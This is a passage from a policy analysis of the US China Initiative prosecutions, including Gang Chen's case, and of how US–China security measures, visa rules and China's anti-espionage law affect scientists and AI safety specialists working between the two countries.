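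In July 2021, prosecutors dropped five cases against Chinese researchers in two days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump's anti-spy 'China Initiative' is unraveling* (2021). They had already dropped a case against a researcher in Cleveland that month. In September, a judge acquitted Anming Hu, a Tennessee professor accused of hiding a Chinese post when he applied for NASA funding.

Prosecutors also won some cases. In November 2021 a jury convicted Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer, of plotting to steal American aviation technology, the kind of spying the department had set out to stop. A month later another jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, of lying about his Chinese ties and income rather than of spying.

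### The prosecution of Gang Chen

Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, was born in China and had become an American citizen. Agents arrested him on 14 January 2021, and a grand jury indicted him days later. The US Department of Justice's *MIT Professor Indicted on Charges Relating to Grant Fraud* lists two counts of wire fraud, one of failing to report a foreign bank account and one of making a false statement on a tax return. Wire fraud carried up to 20 years in prison.

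Prosecutors mainly accused Chen of hiding several Chinese advisory roles when he applied for an Energy Department grant in 2017. They also said he had received about $29 million in foreign funding since 2013, including $19 million from a university in Shenzhen. MIT's president replied that the Shenzhen agreement was with MIT, not with Chen. Times Higher Education's *US set to drop charges against MIT's Chen on China research funds* (2022) reported that MIT supported Chen, unlike the employers of many other accused academics.

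The case depended on whether Chen had to disclose the roles. Prosecutors recommended dropping it partly because of new witness testimony that investigators obtained after the arrest, according to Fox Business' *US dismisses criminal charges against MIT professor accused of hiding China ties*. Energy Department officials had reportedly told them that the 2017 application didn't require the disclosures. On 20 January 2022 prosecutors asked the court to dismiss the charges because they could "no longer meet [their] burden of proof at trial" (Associated Press, 2022).

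So investigators seem to have answered the central question only after arresting him. Chen kept his job and had an expensive legal defence, but the case still took up a year of his life. "I know I will never be the same Gang Chen again," he said, according to Bloomberg's *DOJ Ends Trump's Troubled 'China Initiative' After Failures, Criticism* (2022).

### Whether the threat justified the programme

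Chinese espionage is a real problem. Matthew Olsen, who ended the initiative, said in *Countering Nation-State Threats* (2022) that China's government "stands apart" from other threats. His examples included four recent espionage cases, stolen semiconductor technology and the hacking of Microsoft's email servers. The Justice Department kept bringing such cases after the initiative ended. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China. Tromblay (2025) argues in *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* that insiders do the most damage and that Chinese talent programmes, which recruit scientists from abroad, have encouraged some of them.

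When the department launched the initiative, it said that about 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, according to WorldECR (2022). That share depends partly on where investigators look. It also excludes ordinary trade secret theft cases, about 60% of which the department found had some connection to China. The lawyer Andrew Kim counted both kinds of case from 1996 to 2020 for the Committee of 100, an association of prominent Chinese Americans. He found that just under half of the defendants were accused of stealing secrets to benefit China, according to MIT Technology Review.

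Kim also found that prosecutors brought Economic Espionage Act charges disproportionately against people of Chinese heritage, but won convictions against them significantly less often than against other defendants. The lower conviction rate is consistent with prosecutors charging them on weaker evidence, but it doesn't prove bias, since some defendants may stay in China and never stand trial.

*The China Initiative must end* (Thorp, 2022), an editorial by the editor of the *Science* journals, found little evidence that the programme had been "worth the heartache and expense". Olsen defended his colleagues' motives but conceded that grouping the cases under China's name had made the department appear to apply a lower standard to people with Chinese ties.

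The security argument for the China Initiative is strong for stolen secrets but weak for incomplete grant forms, which were the subject of the initiative's largest group of cases.

### How researchers reacted

Yu Xie, Xihong Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States between December 2021 and March 2022. They reported the results in *Caught in the Crossfire*, a 2022 preprint that the journal PNAS published in 2023. *Reverse Brain Drain?*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, summarises them.

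| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Didn't feel safe as an academic researcher | 72% |
| Worried about collaborating with China | 65% |
| Had considered leaving the United States | 61% |
| Wanted to avoid applying for federal grants (grant holders only) | 45% |
| Wanted to contribute to American leadership in science | 89% |

Among the 445 who intended to avoid federal grants, 84% feared legal trouble over mistakes in the forms. Engineers and computer scientists were among the most likely to avoid grants, which matters for AI. But the researchers surveyed people they could reach rather than a random sample, and frightened scientists may have been more likely to answer. The survey also ran while Chen's case was in the news. The survey is good evidence that many scientists were afraid, but the percentages may be too high.

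The same team used publication records to find scientists with Chinese surnames who started their careers in the United States and later moved abroad. Departures rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, with a 75% increase after the initiative began. The share going to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48% to 67%, and those destinations account for about three quarters of the growth in departures.

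Departures were already rising before 2018. If the 75% compares 2021 with 2018, about 1,500 scientists left in 2018, which implies growth of roughly 6.6% a year since 2010. If that growth had continued, about 1,800 would have left in 2021, about 800 fewer than did. The pandemic and better job offers in China probably also contributed, so the initiative is unlikely to explain all 800.

*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) has a better design, but it studies a related campaign by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. In 2018 the NIH began asking universities about scientists with undisclosed foreign support. By July 2021 it had asked about at least 214 scientists, and 90% of the cases concerned China.

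The researchers compared 35,140 American life scientists who had worked with colleagues in China with 78,086 who had worked only with colleagues in other foreign countries. Citations fell for both groups, since newer papers have had less time to collect them. On a logarithmic scale, the average fell by 0.96 for the China group and 0.87 for the others, a relative decline of about 9% for the China group. After adjusting for earlier productivity and ethnicity, the researchers estimated the relative decline at 10.5%. The number of papers in medical journals fell by only about 2%, so the main change was in how often other scientists cited the work.

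The gap began to shrink in 2019, before the pandemic. Asian scientists in the China group suffered more than their colleagues. The 214 known cases are far too few to explain an average decline across 35,000 people, so most of the effect must have come from scientists nobody had accused. In interviews, several said they were less willing to start projects with Chinese partners.

Prosecution was rare. Bloomberg's 38% is only 19 cases, which would be about one in 1,800 of the China group even if every defendant had been a life scientist. The risk was higher for someone with Chinese heritage and a paid post in China, and the prospect of losing a year or a career is enough to deter people even when the risk is low. A dialogue organiser or safety researcher may never be investigated but still find that American colleagues turn down joint work.

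### The replacement and attempts at revival

Olsen replaced the initiative with a strategy covering several hostile countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. He said officials in Washington would supervise academic cases and look for evidence that the conduct was intentional, important and linked to national or economic security. Researchers who voluntarily corrected their disclosures would be less likely to face prosecution. The department adopted these policies at its own discretion, so a later administration could change them.

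Some members of Congress want to restore the China Initiative. In September 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34–28 to advance a spending package with instructions to do so (Samson, *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*, 2026). Congress removed the instructions before passing the package in January 2026, after more than 1,000 academics and advocates had campaigned against them (Asian American Scholar Forum, *Community Victory*, 2026).

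A separate bill, the US House of Representatives' *Protect America's Innovation and Economic Security from CCP Act* (2026), cleared committee in June 2026. It would create a "CCP Initiative" in the Justice Department for six years. One of its targets is "nontraditional collectors", meaning people who aren't professional spies but gather sensitive technology on behalf of a foreign government or for its benefit. The bill lists ten subjects for an annual report to Congress, including losses from Chinese hacking, but not the number of cases prosecutors dropped or the number of researchers who left.

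Some lawyers think the initiative has already returned under another name. *'China Initiative 2.0'* (Seth, 2026) reports that Robert Fisher, who defended Chen, used that phrase in June 2026 to describe a large increase in investigations, with few indictments so far. His impression may be skewed because defence lawyers hear from people under investigation, and the government hasn't published figures to check it against. Science and Technology Daily, an official Chinese newspaper with an interest in the story, reports that he also described a shift towards civil suits, visa revocations and questioning at the border, which he thought were quieter but more effective. These methods are also harder to contest, since a traveller whom officers turn back at an airport gets no trial.

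Two 2026 cases are closer to the work of a China specialist. In June the Justice Department shut down websites that posed as consulting firms and offered paid research work to people with national security expertise, according to DiMolfetta's *DOJ shutters alleged China-linked operation targeting current and former feds* (2026). *Chinese 'Businesswoman' Indicted on Charges of Acting as a Foreign Agent* (US Department of Justice, 2026), dated 1 December, describes the second case. Prosecutors allege that Di Jin, a Chinese citizen, met current and former American officials on behalf of Chinese intelligence and used a Beijing think tank as cover. She hasn't been tried.

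Much unofficial diplomacy also takes place through meetings between Beijing think tanks and former American officials. If the allegations are true, Chinese intelligence has made honest Chinese visitors look more suspicious. A specialist can reduce the risk by checking new contacts with people who know their institutions, turning down paid research for unfamiliar clients, and keeping agendas that show each meeting's purpose.

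### Chinese students and researchers going west

In May 2020 Donald Trump issued a proclamation barring Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. Joe Biden kept the proclamation, which doesn't apply to undergraduates. CSET estimated that it could stop 3,000 to 5,000 Chinese students a year from starting American graduate programmes in science and engineering. The government never published a list of the institutions, so applicants from a technical university with military links may not know whether the ban covers them until a consular officer refuses them a visa.

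On 28 May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the United States would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or in "critical fields", which presumably include AI. About two weeks later, as part of a trade truce, Trump said Chinese students were welcome, and in August he spoke of admitting 600,000. The United States had about 266,000 Chinese students in the 2024–25 academic year, 4% fewer than the year before. Also in August, the State Department said it had revoked more than 6,000 student visas in 2025 across all nationalities.

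Rubio's threat therefore didn't lead to mass expulsions of Chinese students, at least in the first months, but it showed that a student's right to stay could depend on trade talks. Someone choosing where to do a five-year doctorate in AI safety has to consider that, even if current policy is friendly.

Britain vets Chinese postgraduates in AI and other subjects that could be used in advanced conventional weapons. Its process is more predictable, because applicants who are delayed or refused usually find out before they move.

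Chinese authorities also restrict travel. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they might reveal secrets. The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Organizers of safety dialogues most need to invite staff like these.

Suppose an organiser invites ten researchers from Beijing to a workshop in San Francisco. If each has an 80% chance of getting their employer's permission, and those who get it have a 70% chance of getting an American visa in time, the organiser can expect five or six to come. If the workshop is in Singapore, which Chinese citizens can visit briefly without a visa, the organiser can expect about eight. Employers may also be more willing to approve a trip to Singapore. But American officials may be less likely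 to attend, so the better location depends on whose presence matters more.

### Westerners going to China

About 11,600 Americans studied in China in the 2018–19 academic year, according to the Institute of International Education. In 2021–22, when China's borders were nearly closed, 211 did. The number rose only to 469 the next year and was still below 2,000 in 2023–24, although Xi Jinping had invited 50,000 young Americans to visit over five years.

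The pandemic explains the collapse better than politics does, but the slow recovery suggests that students also worry about safety and their later careers. Several years of future specialists never got the experience. Those who do go will probably be more useful in the 2030s because they are rarer, though they will have fewer peers to learn from.

China's revised anti-espionage law took effect in July 2023. It extended the definition of spying beyond state secrets to other documents and data "related to national security and interests", which it does not define. That spring, police had raided or questioned staff at several foreign consulting and research firms. Reading published standards is probably safe, but interviewing suppliers to find out how many chips DeepSeek has might not be, even if the purpose is to help verify an AI agreement. A researcher should get legal advice before collecting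 unpublished information, and should also consider the risk to Chinese interviewees, who will still be in China after the researcher leaves.

The worst outcome is detention. In December 2018 Chinese security officers seized Michael Kovrig, a Canadian analyst at the International Crisis Group, days after Canada arrested a Huawei executive at America's request. They held him for more than 1,000 days. His work resembled what China specialists do at think tanks, and better record-keeping would have done little to protect him, because China wanted leverage over Canada. Such cases are very rare, but the risk depends on relations between governments and can rise suddenly.

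An exit ban, which stops someone from leaving China, is a less extreme danger. The authorities can impose one over a criminal investigation, a business dispute or a relative's case, and people sometimes learn of it only at the airport. In July 2025, news outlets reported that China had stopped a Wells Fargo banker and a US Commerce Department employee, both Chinese Americans, from leaving.

China can also punish an entire institution. In March 2021, in response to European sanctions on Chinese officials, it sanctioned the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin, which 80,000 Hours describes as Europe's leading think tank on China. The sanctions bar those covered from travelling to China or doing business there. In April 2025 China lifted its sanctions on members of the European Parliament but not those on MERICS. An analyst offered a job there may want to ask how the staff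 now research a country they may be unable to visit.

At the same time, China is trying to attract foreign scientists. Its K visa, launched in October 2025, lets young people in science and technology apply without an employer's invitation and gives them more flexible stays. The visa should help an engineer look for a safety job in Beijing, but it is less useful to a policy analyst and doesn't protect anyone from an exit ban or the anti-espionage law.

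### Who bears the cost

People of Chinese origin often have the most useful skills for this work, including native Mandarin, knowledge of the country from their families, and old classmates in Chinese laboratories. But they face the most suspicion from both governments. American prosecutors charged them disproportionately, and the NIH inquiries harmed Asian scientists' work more than their colleagues'. In China, a naturalised American visiting relatives may be more likely than a tourist to face an exit ban, because officials may treat them as Chinese and have more ways to put pressure on the family.

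Studying abroad for more than six months may also disqualify Chinese citizens from certain public jobs at home, such as some police posts, according to 80,000 Hours. These aren't AI policy jobs, but the rule suggests that foreign experience can count against applicants for government jobs in both countries.

Worsening US–China relations would put a Chinese citizen with an American doctorate at greater risk than an equally able American graduate with no Chinese relatives. The American may lose access to China but can still work at home. The Chinese graduate could lose an American visa, have trouble getting permission to leave China again, and arouse suspicion in both countries. The expected benefit of hiring the Chinese graduate may well be higher, but the graduate bears most of the added risk.

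Hiring fewer people of Chinese origin would be a bad response for AI safety groups. It would be unfair, often illegal in the United States, and would deprive the groups of the people best able to do the work. The groups could instead take on more of the risk themselves. MIT's support for Chen is a useful model, though a small nonprofit would need insurance or a shared legal fund to offer anything similar. A funder could also pay for immigration advice, guarantee a salary if a visa problem interrupts someone's work, and support posts in Singapore or Britain for people who can't safely depend on either the US or the Chinese government.

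Employers should also let staff refuse a trip without explaining why. A worker with elderly parents in Shanghai may not want to tell a manager why a public statement or a meeting with an official worries them. If only people without family in China can safely be visible, they will give the speeches and get the credit, while colleagues who know the country better work anonymously or leave the field.
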